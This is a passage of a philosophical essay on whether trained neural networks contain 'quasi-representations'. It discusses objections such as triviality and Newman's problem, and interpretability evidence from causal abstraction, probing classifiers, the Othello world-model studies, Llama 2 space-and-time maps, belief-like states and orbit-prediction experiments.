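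Kieval cites both GraphCast and AlphaFold 2 as networks tailored to their tasks, but AlphaFold 2 fits the account better. Its updates in groups of three reflect a geometrical fact about every possible protein, and its use of related sequences reflects a theory of how proteins evolve. GraphCast's mesh reflects the shape of the Earth, and its mix of short and long edges suits how weather interacts across scales. But nothing in GraphCast's design requires it to conserve mass or keep winds in balance with pressure, so on Kieval's account scientists have less reason to trust its internal states than AlphaFold 2's.

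Some evidence from weather models suggests that design matters less than Kieval supposes. Craig's comparisons indicate that AI weather models with quite different architectures represent the atmosphere in similar ways. If a graph network and a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, develop similar internal states, the training data and the task may explain more of the fit than the architecture does. But the models could also be similar because they share errors, since most of them learned from ERA5.

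Kieval would not accept the cyclone feature as a substitute for a design shaped by theory. Experiments like MacMillan and Ouellette's can show that a network uses information about storms, but in Kieval's view this does not necessarily give people a representation they can reason with. The objection does not apply to quasi-representations, which must play a role in the network's processing but need not be usable by anyone outside it.

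## Whether every system contains quasi-representations

If quasi-representations don't have to be usable by anyone, they may be very common, and perhaps everything contains some. In *Explaining AI's successes*, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel defend their argument against this worry, which they call triviality, and against a separate worry about underspecification.

The triviality objection is that the definition, as worded, seems to apply to every system. A stone would represent the weather if it were about the weather, so it seems to quasi-represent the weather, as well as the French Revolution and the rules of chess. If that is all quasi-representation requires, we would learn nothing about GraphCast by finding quasi-representations in it.

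Even if no stone contained quasi-representations, underspecification would still be a problem. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel infer from a network's accurate forecasts that something inside it fits the world, but this leaves open which of its states fit and which part of the world they fit.

### What a stone lacks

Facchin points out in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* that we could stipulate that a mug represents Napoleon. The conditions of structure, fit and role in processing are meant to keep such objects from counting as quasi-representations.

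The Weather Rock, a joke device, shows why structure and fit aren't enough. It is a stone on a string with a sign saying that a wet stone means rain and a swinging stone means wind. The stone's states vary with the weather and match it almost perfectly. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) mentions it as something that represents for us and not for the system itself. It isn't a quasi-representation either, because nothing in the stone uses its wetness to produce an output.

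A stone lying in the sun is harder to exclude. Its temperature at dusk is higher after a sunny day, and that temperature determines how much heat it gives off at night. On a thin enough reading of "role", the stone's temperature quasi-represents the day's sunshine. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel can reply that their argument concerns only systems that predict successfully, so it doesn't apply to stones.

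This reply avoids silly conclusions about stones, but it doesn't make the notion informative. A badly trained weather network also has hidden states that vary with its input and affect its output. If those states count, good and bad forecasters both contain quasi-representations, and success is no evidence of them. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel want a notion thin enough for anti-realists to accept, but it is too thin if poor forecasters satisfy it as easily as good ones. The states have to fit the weather closely enough, and in the right respects, to make the forecasts accurate.

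### Which states fit what

Pizzochero and Ratti raise a version of the underspecification objection. Their cancer-detecting network could have relied on the staining to do well on new slides from the hospital that supplied its training slides. They therefore conclude that success on unseen inputs is not evidence that a network has quasi-represented its target.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Suppose we start out thinking the network is equally likely to rely on tissue, on staining or on nothing useful, and suppose it will succeed in the first two cases but fail in the third. Its success then raises the probability of each of the first two from a third to a half. So success is equally good evidence that the network has quasi-represented cancer and that it has picked up the staining, and a doctor at another hospital would need to know which it has done.

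The bare claim that some state of a network fits some part of the world, under some mapping, becomes useful only when someone specifies the states, the target and the mapping well enough to test them. A defender could answer that scientists often infer that something exists before they can say what it is. Gregor Mendel, for example, concluded from experiments on peas that plants pass on discrete factors to their offspring, decades before anyone knew what the factors were made of. But Mendel could describe how the factors behaved, including that they produced the visible forms of a trait in a ratio of about three to one. No comparable prediction follows from the bare claim about networks.

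According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, different models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve. Landau and Keren reply that convergence isn't enough to show that a shared internal structure fits the world, because it may reflect a spurious correlation. For example, five networks trained on slides from one hospital could all converge on that hospital's staining. Landau and Keren suggest strengthening the hypothesis by examining what a system does with its states when it performs a task.

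### How easy it is to find a match

Giere's complaint that everything is similar to everything else applies to fit. On many summer days, the temperature in Lisbon rises in the morning and falls in the evening. So does the number of people in a Lisbon office building, and so might the activation of a hidden unit in a network that has nothing to do with weather.

His other point, that similarity is mutual, is less of a problem for quasi-representations. If a unit's activation matches the temperature in Lisbon, the temperature also matches the activation. But the network uses the activation to produce a forecast, while the atmosphere doesn't use the temperature to produce anything about the network. The activation's role in processing therefore gives the relation a direction. This role doesn't give a direction to the similarity between two networks trained on the same weather records, since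 each may use states that match the other's. In that case, only the task makes the weather the target rather than the other network's states.

Sullivan raises the opposite worry, that networks may have too little similarity to their targets. A well-known network for detecting melanoma learned from resized and altered photographs, which it processes as arrays of red, green and blue values. This is very different from how a dermatologist examines skin. The same network can therefore resemble its target in endless ways or in hardly any, depending on which respects count.

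A structural match can be very easy to get, although it looks more demanding because it requires relations among internal states to match relations among things in the world. Max Newman's 1928 objection to Bertrand Russell shows this. Russell had argued in 1927 that physics gives us knowledge only of the structure of the world behind our perceptions. Newman, a mathematician, replied that if this were so, we would know almost nothing about that world except how many things it contains. Mauricio Suárez also rejects structural correspondence, along with similarity, as a theory of representation, as Downes notes in a blog post about Suárez's work.

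Newman's point works for any four objects and any four cities. We can pair a cup, a key, a shoe and a lemon with Oslo, Berlin, Rome and Tunis, listed from north to south. If we say that one object "outranks" another when its city is farther north, the objects rank in the order cup, key, shoe, lemon. Every fact about which of these cities is north of which then has a counterpart among the objects. We can match distances in the same way. Oslo is about 840 kilometres from Berlin, so we can define a quantity that has the value 840 for the pair of cup and key.

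"Outranks" is a legitimate relation because in mathematics a relation is just a set of ordered pairs. Four objects form 12 ordered pairs of different objects, and each pair can be in the set or not, so there are 2¹², or 4,096, such relations. Whatever the pattern among the cities, one of these relations will match it. So when we say that the objects stand in some relation with the same structure as the cities, we are saying only that there are four objects.

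The usual remedy is to allow only relations that matter independently of the match, such as "heavier than". With the same pairing, the match now holds only if the cup is the heaviest, followed by the key, the shoe and the lemon. This is one of 24 possible orders, and these objects almost certainly aren't in it. But if we can choose the pairing after weighing the objects, we can guarantee a match again by pairing Oslo with the heaviest, Berlin with the next heaviest, and so on. A match in order is therefore informative only if both the relation and the pairing are fixed beforehand. With ten objects it would be very informative, since only one of 3,628,800 possible orders would match.

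### Matching a network to an algorithm

The same problem arises for anyone who looks for a model of the world inside a network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, imagine a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner using a camera. Its internal state contains a world model if some function g can read a simplified description of the room from that state, such as the robot's position on a floor plan:

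g(internal state) = φ(world).

The function φ maps the real room directly to the floor plan. If any functions are allowed, the equation is trivial, because we can apply any g to the internal state, call the result a description of the world and define φ as whatever makes the two sides equal. Li and colleagues therefore require g and φ to belong to classes of simple functions that researchers choose in advance.

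Another way to make the match more demanding is to require it to survive changes to the network. This is the idea behind causal abstraction, a theory of when a simpler algorithm describes what a more complicated system does. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the relation within each pair is the same. The answer is "yes" for two squares and two circles, because both pairs match, and for a square with a star and a circle with a triangle, because both pairs differ. The answer is "no" for two squares and a circle with a triangle, because only the first pair matches.

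An obvious algorithm has three steps. It works out whether the objects in the first pair match and stores the answer as B₁, does the same for the second pair and stores the answer as B₂, then checks whether B₁ and B₂ are equal. To find out whether a network follows this algorithm, researchers propose a translation from its activations to B₁ and B₂. They then change the activations and check that

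translation of the changed network = algorithm after the matching change.

Suppose the network is given a pair of squares and a pair made up of a circle and a triangle, and it outputs "no". Researchers replace the activations that supposedly carry B₂ with those the network has when the second pair is two circles. In the algorithm, changing B₂ from "different" to "same" changes the answer to "yes", so the network's answer should also change to "yes". If the network's answer matches the algorithm's for every permitted change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

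A hand-built network can do this with separate units for each pair. One unit computes the first number minus the second, another computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with zero. The two units have equal values only if the objects match, so B₁ is easy to read. But in a network trained on this task, Geiger and other colleagues could not find B₁ and B₂ in separate groups of units. They did find them after rotating the activation space, which means describing the layer by weighted sums of its units instead of by individual units.

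Researchers who allow translations have to decide which ones to allow. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes the final answer directly from all four objects and separately records whether the first pair match. The circuit never uses that record, and no part of it records whether the second pair match. But we can work that out from the record and the final answer. If the answer is "yes", the second pair have the same relation as the first, and if it is "no", they have the opposite one. With a flexible enough translation, the circuit therefore follows the three-step algorithm, even though it never compares the second pair on its own. Most people would say that the translation, not the circuit, does this step.

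Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm for the network's task if there are no limits on the translation. As Geiger and colleagues summarise these assumptions, the network must give the right outputs for the task and be big enough for the algorithm to fit inside it, and each layer must turn different states into different states, at least roughly.

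The last assumption helps explain the result. If no layer merges two different states, each hidden layer still contains all the information in the network's input. A powerful enough translation can then recover the input from a hidden layer and itself compute any intermediate step of any algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues report striking difficulty finding such translations in practice, even with reversible networks of several layers. But on one language task, Sutter and colleagues perfectly matched an algorithm to language models with random weights, which could not do the task. Since training had put no structure into these models, the structure they found must have come from the translation.

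This is a problem for the argument from predictive success. A large weather network that forecasts well may meet all the assumptions. If it does, and there are no limits on the translation, it would match both an algorithm that tracks pressure systems and one that looks up each forecast in an enormous table. If a quasi-representation needed only such a match, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel's conclusion would follow almost automatically from predictive success, but it would not help explain that success.

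In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Theorems like this also put no restrictions on the mapping between the model and the world, so they don't show how anything inside the regulator represents its surroundings, although Geiger and colleagues point out that they often sound encouraging.

### Restrictions on the mapping

Researchers usually require the translation to be linear, so a variable such as B₁ must be a weighted sum of activations. This excludes the circuit that never compares the second pair, because no weighted sum of its two records distinguishes agreement from disagreement. A linear translation is also unlikely to be doing the hard part of the task.

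But some networks store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe an experiment in which Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat lists of symbols. Each symbol had its own direction in the space of activations, and its position in the list determined how far the state moved in that direction. Suppose the first symbol moves the state by 100 units, the second by 10 and the third by 1. To read the third symbol, one first has to identify the other two and subtract their contributions, which a single weighted sum can't do. A linear restriction would miss these states, although the networks depend on them. This may matter less for larger systems, since Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stored such a variable non-linearly.

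Dropping the restriction leads to the dilemma in Sutter and colleagues' title. Suppose a linear translation agrees with an algorithm in 80% of tests, a slightly curved one in 95% and a very complicated one in all of them. The theory of causal abstraction doesn't determine how much complexity is worth accepting for a better match. A sensible limit would be the complexity of what the rest of the network can compute. If the layers that use a state can extract a variable from it, a translation of similar complexity isn't adding anything the network couldn't compute itself. Neuroscientists sometimes defend linear translations this way, since a later group of neurons could easily compute a weighted sum of its inputs.

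Even a simple translation may find structure that was already in the data. Counts of how often words occur near each other contain a rough linear map of world geography, so a network that received these counts as input would not need to learn one. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can read it directly from the input. This test is a good way to find out what training has added, but as a condition on quasi-representations it would wrongly exclude a temperature reading that a network kept from its input and used in its forecast.

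Fixing the mapping in advance rules out matches that someone constructs afterwards. Suppose a stone has a different microscopic state on each of 30 days. Once we know the weather, we can write a table that pairs each state with "rain" or "dry" so that the stone's states match the weather perfectly. If we had to write the table beforehand, and each day had an independent 50% chance of rain, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 2³⁰, about one in a billion.

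Taken strictly, this restriction would also exclude real discoveries. Nobody had specified GraphCast's cyclone feature before MacMillan and Ouellette searched thousands of candidates for one that matched storms. A milder rule allows researchers to choose a mapping using some of the data, if they then test it unchanged on the rest. They also have to account for how many candidates they tried, since the best of thousands will often match by luck.

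Neither restriction shows that the network uses the state. To show this, researchers have to intervene, as MacMillan and Ouellette did when they strengthened Hurricane Ida. An intervention excludes the Weather Rock. It also excludes the unused record in Geiger and colleagues' circuit if researchers may change only the record and not rewire the rest of the circuit. Researchers who intervene still need to limit the translation, because Sutter and colleagues' result is about translations that pass causal tests.

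Requiring a causal effect can also exclude too much. A weather-forecasting network might compute air pressure in two places and use either one if the other fails, so an engineer who removed them one at a time would see no change in the forecast and conclude that neither mattered. Removing both would show that they matter, but in a large network nobody can test every combination.

Testing translations on new cases rules out tables that fit only the examples people used to write them. It also gives researchers a reason to care which translation they use. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who can tell whether pairs of shapes and faces match, and then sees pairs of arrows for the first time. If the child follows the three-step algorithm, B₂ should take the right value for arrows too. A translation that has little to do with how the child's mind works might fit every earlier answer without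 predicting what the child will do with arrows.

It is harder to say how new a case has to be. In Pizzochero and Ratti's experiment, correctly classified images from the second hospital were hardly further from the training images, in the network's encoding, than new images from the training hospital were. They also point out that users of many popular models can't tell which cases are new because they don't know what was in the training data.

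A mapping should have to succeed over a stated range of conditions that is wider than the range used to find it. Requiring success in all conditions would be too strict. Mercury freezes at about −39°C, so a mercury thermometer is useless in a Siberian winter, but its column still matches the temperature in a kitchen. Similarly, a weather network that fails on record-breaking storms may still track ordinary weather.

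These restrictions work best together. Researchers can choose a simple mapping using one set of data, keep it fixed, change the states it identifies and see whether the outputs change as expected in new conditions. If a state passes this test, its fit is very unlikely to be a product of the mapping. A state that fails might still be a quasi-representation, because the system could have a backup for it or the state could have an unusual format.

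### Thermostats, firing pins and maps

A state may pass all these tests without doing anything that deserves to be called representing. Many thermostats contain a strip of two metals that bends as the room warms and switches off the heating when it has bent far enough. The strip easily meets the conditions of structure, fit and role, because the mapping from bend to temperature is simple, it holds in new rooms, and bending the strip by hand can switch off the heating.

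Facchin agrees with Ramsey that such a strip is only a causal mediator, which passes an influence along. A gun's firing pin is another. Its position reliably indicates whether someone has pulled the trigger, and designers include it for that reason, but a gun isn't a representational system. Facchin argues that if the strip and the pin counted as representations, so would almost anything that reliably responds to its surroundings. Calling them representations also wouldn't help explain how they work.

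Many philosophers think that structural representations have a stronger claim to be representations than receptors do, because a system uses them as a traveller uses a map. Facchin tests this on the account he considers most demanding, Paweł Gładziejewski's. On this account, a structural representation has a structure like its target's, guides what the system does, can operate when the target is absent, and lets the system detect its own errors. Facchin argues that some simple receptors meet all these conditions. If receptors are just causal mediators, meeting the conditions can't be enough to make something a representation.

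Facchin's argument creates a particular difficulty for quasi-representations. On a theory like Fred Dretske's, a state is about something if a system acquired it because it indicates that thing. The firing pin then has aboutness but is still not a representation, so it must lack something else. If a quasi-representation may lack only aboutness, neither the pin nor the thermostat's strip qualifies. If structural representations have the same problem, GraphCast's cyclone feature may not qualify either, however well it fits storms. A lower standard would include the cyclone feature, along with every thermostat. The notion wouldn't be trivial, since the Weather Rock would still fail, but a network's quasi-representations would be much less remarkable than the word suggests.

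Defenders of structural representation can reply that a map has a use that a thermostat's strip doesn't. *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars*, which predates Facchin's paper, describes the brain as containing a network of maps of causes and probabilities. These maps cover the parts of the environment that matter to the organism and help it perceive and act. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, makes the difference more precise with a further condition. A relation between two internal states represents a relation between two things only if the system has operations that exploit the relation between the states.

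Mallory finds such operations in the attention heads of large language models. Attention heads compare the activations for different words by multiplying them and adding up the products, and the result affects later processing. Mallory finds no similar operation in a recurrent network that compresses everything into one hidden state without comparing the activations of different words. A thermostat fails the condition even more clearly. Its strip has only one bend at a time, and nothing compares that bend with any other. A switch that closed at 20 degrees and had no other structure would control the heating just as well.

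Facchin could answer that comparing two activations is only a more complicated kind of causal mediation. In one sense it is, because everything in a network happens through causes, but the explanation of success is different. A traveller would get lost if we rearranged the lines on a map, even if each street kept its name and length, whereas the heating would work as before if we rearranged the thermostat strip's other bends and kept the one at 20 degrees. A state whose relations to other states affect success in this way does more than a firing pin, even if it isn't about anything.

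## Evidence from inside trained networks

Researchers who want to know whether a trained network contains states like this usually start with a probe, a small model that they train to read a feature of the world off the network's activations. Yetman explains the method with a network that translates between English and French. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether its first hidden layer carries information about the language of the input. The engineer runs thousands of sentences through the network, records the layer's activations each time and labels each record "English" or "French". The simplest probe gives each activation a weight and adds up the results:

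score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

The h's are the activations, and a high score counts as a guess of "French". Training adjusts the w's and b so that the guesses match the labels, while the translation network's weights stay fixed. The engineer then tests the probe on new sentences.

A probe's results set a lower limit on mutual information, as Harding (2023) explains in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*:

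I(Z, h) ≥ H(Z) − L.

Z is the feature, h is the layer's activations, and L is the probe's average loss on new cases, which measures in bits how far its predicted probabilities are from the right labels. If half the sentences are French, H(Z) is 1 bit, so if a probe's loss is 0.2 bits, the layer carries at least 0.8 bits of information about the language. It may carry more, because a better probe might have a smaller loss. A failed probe is therefore only weak evidence that the information is missing. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but an adult may manage even if the child gets stuck.

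A successful probe establishes a correlation. Belinkov notes in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that researchers have often taken it to show more, such as that a network's representations are good. But the later layers of the translation network may not use whatever separates French from English in the first layer.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if representing something only meant carrying information about it, nothing special would prevent language models from representing the world. But information alone cannot account for error. On Dretske's notion of information, for instance, a state can carry the information that it is raining only if it is raining.

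### Control tasks and interventions

A powerful probe can succeed by learning the answers itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to detect this. Suppose a probe reads parts of speech from a language model's activations. In a control task, each word gets a fixed random label, so "cat" is always a 7 and "run" is always a 3. The language model never learned these labels, so the probe can do well only by memorising which label goes with which word. If the probe is right 97% of the time about parts of speech and 92% of the time about the random labels, the first score is weak evidence about the language model. A simpler probe that scores 97% and 70% provides much better evidence.

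Researchers can also train the same probe on a network with random weights to see how much of the feature was easy to read from the input. Li and colleagues (2025) add a check on the output, because a network trained to rate reviews as positive or negative will naturally have a hidden state that matches the rating. They call a world model "emergent" only if no function as simple as the probe could read it off the output.

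None of these controls shows that the network uses the state. Showing that requires an intervention. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose activation predicted very well whether a review was positive. The network wrote positive text when they fixed this unit at one and negative text when they fixed it at zero. The unit's activation clearly affected the tone, although it did not determine which character came next.

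### Harding's tests of information, use and misrepresentation

Harding combines probes and interventions in an account of when a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding proposes an experiment for each condition and regards the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition.

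A successful probe is enough to show that an internal state carries information about a property. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers remove it and check whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model continuing "The man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If researchers remove the information that the subject is singular, the probabilities should move towards 50% each. If the model switches to "was" instead, the intervention has probably disturbed something else, such as tense. Harding therefore requires the intervention to make every plausible probe for the property less certain, while leaving the readings of probes for other properties nearly unchanged. Researchers can't train every plausible probe, but they can train several and treat them as a sample.

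To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from Google, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. BERT may have misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, researchers would change the activations until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, keep other properties fixed, and check whether BERT now gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical.

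A quasi-representation can pass the tests for information and use, which require only a correlation and a role in processing. It can also pass the test for misrepresentation. In that experiment, researchers change the activations to bring the state closer to its usual values for nouns, and the output improves. This could happen even if the state is not about parts of speech, because the researchers supply the labels. The experiment can show that a mismatch between the state and a label affects the output, but calling the mismatch an error requires a theory of content.

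The disjunction problem arises here too. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on an online forum, describes a network that cleans up noisy pictures. One of its states usually goes with horses, but a picture of a cow at night also activates it. Harding's experiment doesn't settle whether the state means "horse" or "horse, or cow at night". If researchers replace the state with one that usually goes with cows, the cleaned-up picture should improve on either reading, because "cow" is more useful than "horse, or cow at night". One reader of the dialogue suggests checking what the system goes on to predict. If it confidently fills in a horse's brown coat, "horse" is the better description. This helps, but it assumes that a state's effects determine its content, which not every theory of content accepts.

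Yetman doesn't think a test for representation should include misrepresentation. A map of Toronto that gets the highways right and everything else wrong will still serve a driver who stays on them, so inaccuracy doesn't always explain failure. And knowledge can't be false, but nobody concludes from this that it isn't representational.

### The Othello network

The best-known experiment to combine a probe with an intervention used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, and trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network of the type behind chatbots to continue lists of moves. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as tile names such as "E3". They did not give it the rules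 or a picture of the board.

On new games, the model's preferred move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another version without any games that began with one particular opening, which removed a quarter of the possible games. This version's error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each tile was black, white or empty. The figures below are error rates at each probe's best layer.

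| Type of probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear, with one hidden layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe could hardly have worked out the board by itself, since it did so badly on the untrained network.

For the intervention, the researchers changed the activations until the nonlinear probe decoded a slightly different board from them, for example with one white disc turned black. They repeated the change over five layers, because later layers partly restored the original. If the network used these states, its predictions should now match the legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 test cases, the intervention reduced the average number of mistakes, measured against the altered board and counting both missing and illegal moves, from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could produce the altered board,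 it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

This is good evidence of tracking. The network used the states to choose moves, and they worked even for boards unlike any in its training. We can describe the result without attributing content to the states, because the match between the altered states and the altered board explains the new predictions.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found that a linear probe does work if its labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty". The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, and a linear probe for black discs would have to reverse its weights each time. With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could control the network's moves just by adding vectors to its activations. *Linear Latent World Models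 in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer version of the network.

Other findings weaken the case that the network represents the board as a player does. Li and colleagues cite careful follow-up studies in which it also relied on various brittle heuristics. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks further to report the whole board, and found that the reported board could have several discs wrong and still allow exactly the same legal next moves as the true board. This suggests such a network may be more sensitive to which moves are legal than to the board itself. The two usually change together, and the network's original task only required it to get the moves right.

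### Errors that belong to the probe

The linear probe at first got roughly a dozen tiles wrong on a typical board, even though the Othello network almost never made an illegal move. The nonlinear probe and the new labels show that most of these errors came from the way the researchers read the network's states. *DirectProbe* (2021) points out that a probe's results also depend on the method used to train it and on its random starting weights, so two probes may give different readings of the same activations.

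When a probe's reading doesn't match the board, the network's output can help show whether the error is in the network's state or in the probe. Suppose a probe reads a white disc as black. If the network then outputs a move that would be legal only with a black disc there, its state probably fits the board badly. If it outputs only moves that are legal on the real board, the error is more likely in the probe. Harding's experiment adds a check, because correcting a faulty state should improve the output, while changing a state that the probe merely misread should not. A probe may also detect a different feature from the one its designer intended, in which case its errors are not evidence of errors in the network.

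### Maps of space and time in Llama 2

Othello's world is small and exact, unlike most of what language models deal with. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map of the real world in Meta's Llama 2 language models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places and recorded the activations at the end of each name. A linear probe then predicted each place's latitude and longitude from these activations. They did the same for dates, using 31,321 songs, films and books, among other things.

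They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.89 for release dates and only 0.36 for places in New York City. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better. Asking the model for the location made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens (pieces of text) before the name made the predictions noticeably worse.

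Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model could get such results without having a map. If the model stored only each place's country, the probe could still learn from its training labels where each country lies and put every French town in the middle of France. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out, then applied them to places in that country. For each place, they calculated the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Chance would give 0.5. For the largest model, the average was 0.07 when the country was in the training data and 0.16 when it was not. The probes tended to put the missing country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong spot.

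Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorised how to convert them into ours. If so, many of the towns are misplaced because of errors in the probe. But the model might instead store which of many overlapping regions each town belongs to, where those regions don't follow national borders.

The maps themselves are therefore correlations, but the evidence for dates goes a little further. In the smallest model, Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron whose activation correlated at 0.77 with release dates. They gave the model prompts of the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19" and set the neuron to a range of values. In every case they tried, this could change the model's prediction of the next digits. So the model uses the neuron in dating works, which is part of what tracking requires, but a few prompts aren't enough to show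 that the link holds across conditions.

Word statistics already contain a rough map of the world, so Li and colleagues think it would take more work to show that Llama 2 learned one. *More than Correlation* (2023) reports that linear probes can also recover the latitude and longitude of cities from two other language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) returns to the smallest Llama 2 model with a more flexible method. A standard probe models the date as increasing steadily along one direction in activation space. The newer method searches for several functions of the date that weighted sums of activations can predict, and together these functions trace a curve. It found such a structure for 29,503 works from 1950 to 2020, and a similar one for places in the mainland United States. This better describes how the model stores dates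 and places, but Llama 2 came out in 2023, and the strongest models of 2026 may store them differently.

### Standards for a belief-like state

Some researchers have used probes more ambitiously, to look for a state that marks whether a sentence is true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that such a state should meet to count as belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

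Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes that seemed to do this well, but their sentences included no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

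Coherence requires that the readings fit together. If a model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the reading. Researchers can test this even when nobody knows the facts, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, because the number must be either even or odd. Coherence alone is not enough, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe might also pass.

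Herrmann and Levinstein use "uniformity" to mean that the same method of reading internal states should work for cities, numbers and other subjects. They cite weak evidence against it from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the direction corresponding to truth can differ between positive and negative statements about cities.

The use condition requires the state to play the role of a belief in producing outputs. If researchers shift a model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, it was probably using that state. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, because a model's answer also depends on what it is trying to do. Someone who wants to deceive and someone who wants to inform both benefit from true beliefs, but they say different things.

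A quasi-representation could meet all four standards, because testing them involves comparing the readings with the facts, with one another, across subjects, or with what the model does. None of these comparisons requires the state to be about anything. Herrmann and Levinstein might still call such a state belief-like, since they want to know when it is useful to attribute beliefs. But many quasi-representations would not be candidates for belief. GraphCast's cyclone feature, for example, tracks storms, but it has no negation and no logical combinations with other states, so the coherence standard hardly applies to it.

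### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a more detailed case of tracking. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from 2024, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The task is easy for people, who can see the right-hand margin, but a language model receives only a sequence of tokens. Suppose lines are at most 50 characters long, the current line has 44, and the next word needs 8, including the space before it. To predict a line break here, the model needs something that matches the count so far, the line width and the length of the next word.

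The researchers found that the count lies on a curve in a small part of the model's activation space. Different features are active over different stretches of the curve, much as place cells in a rat's brain fire when it is in a particular place. Attention heads twist the curve, which gives an estimate of how much room is left. The model stores this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a weighted sum is enough to determine whether the word fits. The researchers checked this account by intervening on the states.

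The count therefore tracks the position in the line. The relations among the states matter too, because the model compares one state with another to find how much room is left. This goes beyond anything a thermostat's strip does, and it is the kind of operation Mallory looks for in a representation.

The researchers also looked for ways to fool the model and found that certain characters, such as the "@@" in records of code changes, can disrupt the count when they occur in ordinary text. They call these cases visual illusions, which suggests that the model misrepresents how much room is left. But we can describe them without attributing content to the state. The characters draw the attention heads away from the previous line break, so the state fits the position badly and the prediction gets worse. The mechanism may also work properly in code, where "@@" marks the start of a new passage.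 To call the result an illusion in the strict sense, we would need to know that the state is about the distance to the margin and not about some mixture of distances that worked in training.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues' 2025 paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, also contains a case where prediction and inner structure seem to come apart. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around a star. It learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately, including in solar systems that it had not met before. In the simulation, the planets moved according to Newton's law of gravitation:

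F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r².

F is the force between two bodies, the m's are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

To test whether the network had learned this law, the researchers trained it a little further to output the force on a planet. A few examples should have been enough if its internal states already fitted the forces, but its predictions were poor. The researchers then used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. When they ran it on the network's predicted forces, it produced formulas that made no physical sense and that differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

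A network can predict an orbit without any internal state that tracks the gravitational force. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and someone who knows a planet's ellipse and its speed along it can predict where the planet will be next week. The network may have relied on similar regularities. Its outputs correlate extremely well with the planets' positions, and some of its states probably track features of the orbits, but the experiment found no sign that any state tracks the force.

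This test is also limited, because further training shows only which features a network can readily put to a new use. The network might have a state that fits the force in a form this training failed to exploit, much as the first linear probe failed to detect the board in the Othello network. But if we accept the result, it is a counterexample to the argument from predictive success on a thick notion of quasi-representation, because the network succeeded without having the right structure. It is not a counterexample on a thin notion, which requires only a match with the observed positions. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel can add that the task was to predict positions, so forces were not among the targets. That defence works, but it means that a network's success is little evidence of whether it has captured the law behind its data.

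### Whether separate networks converge

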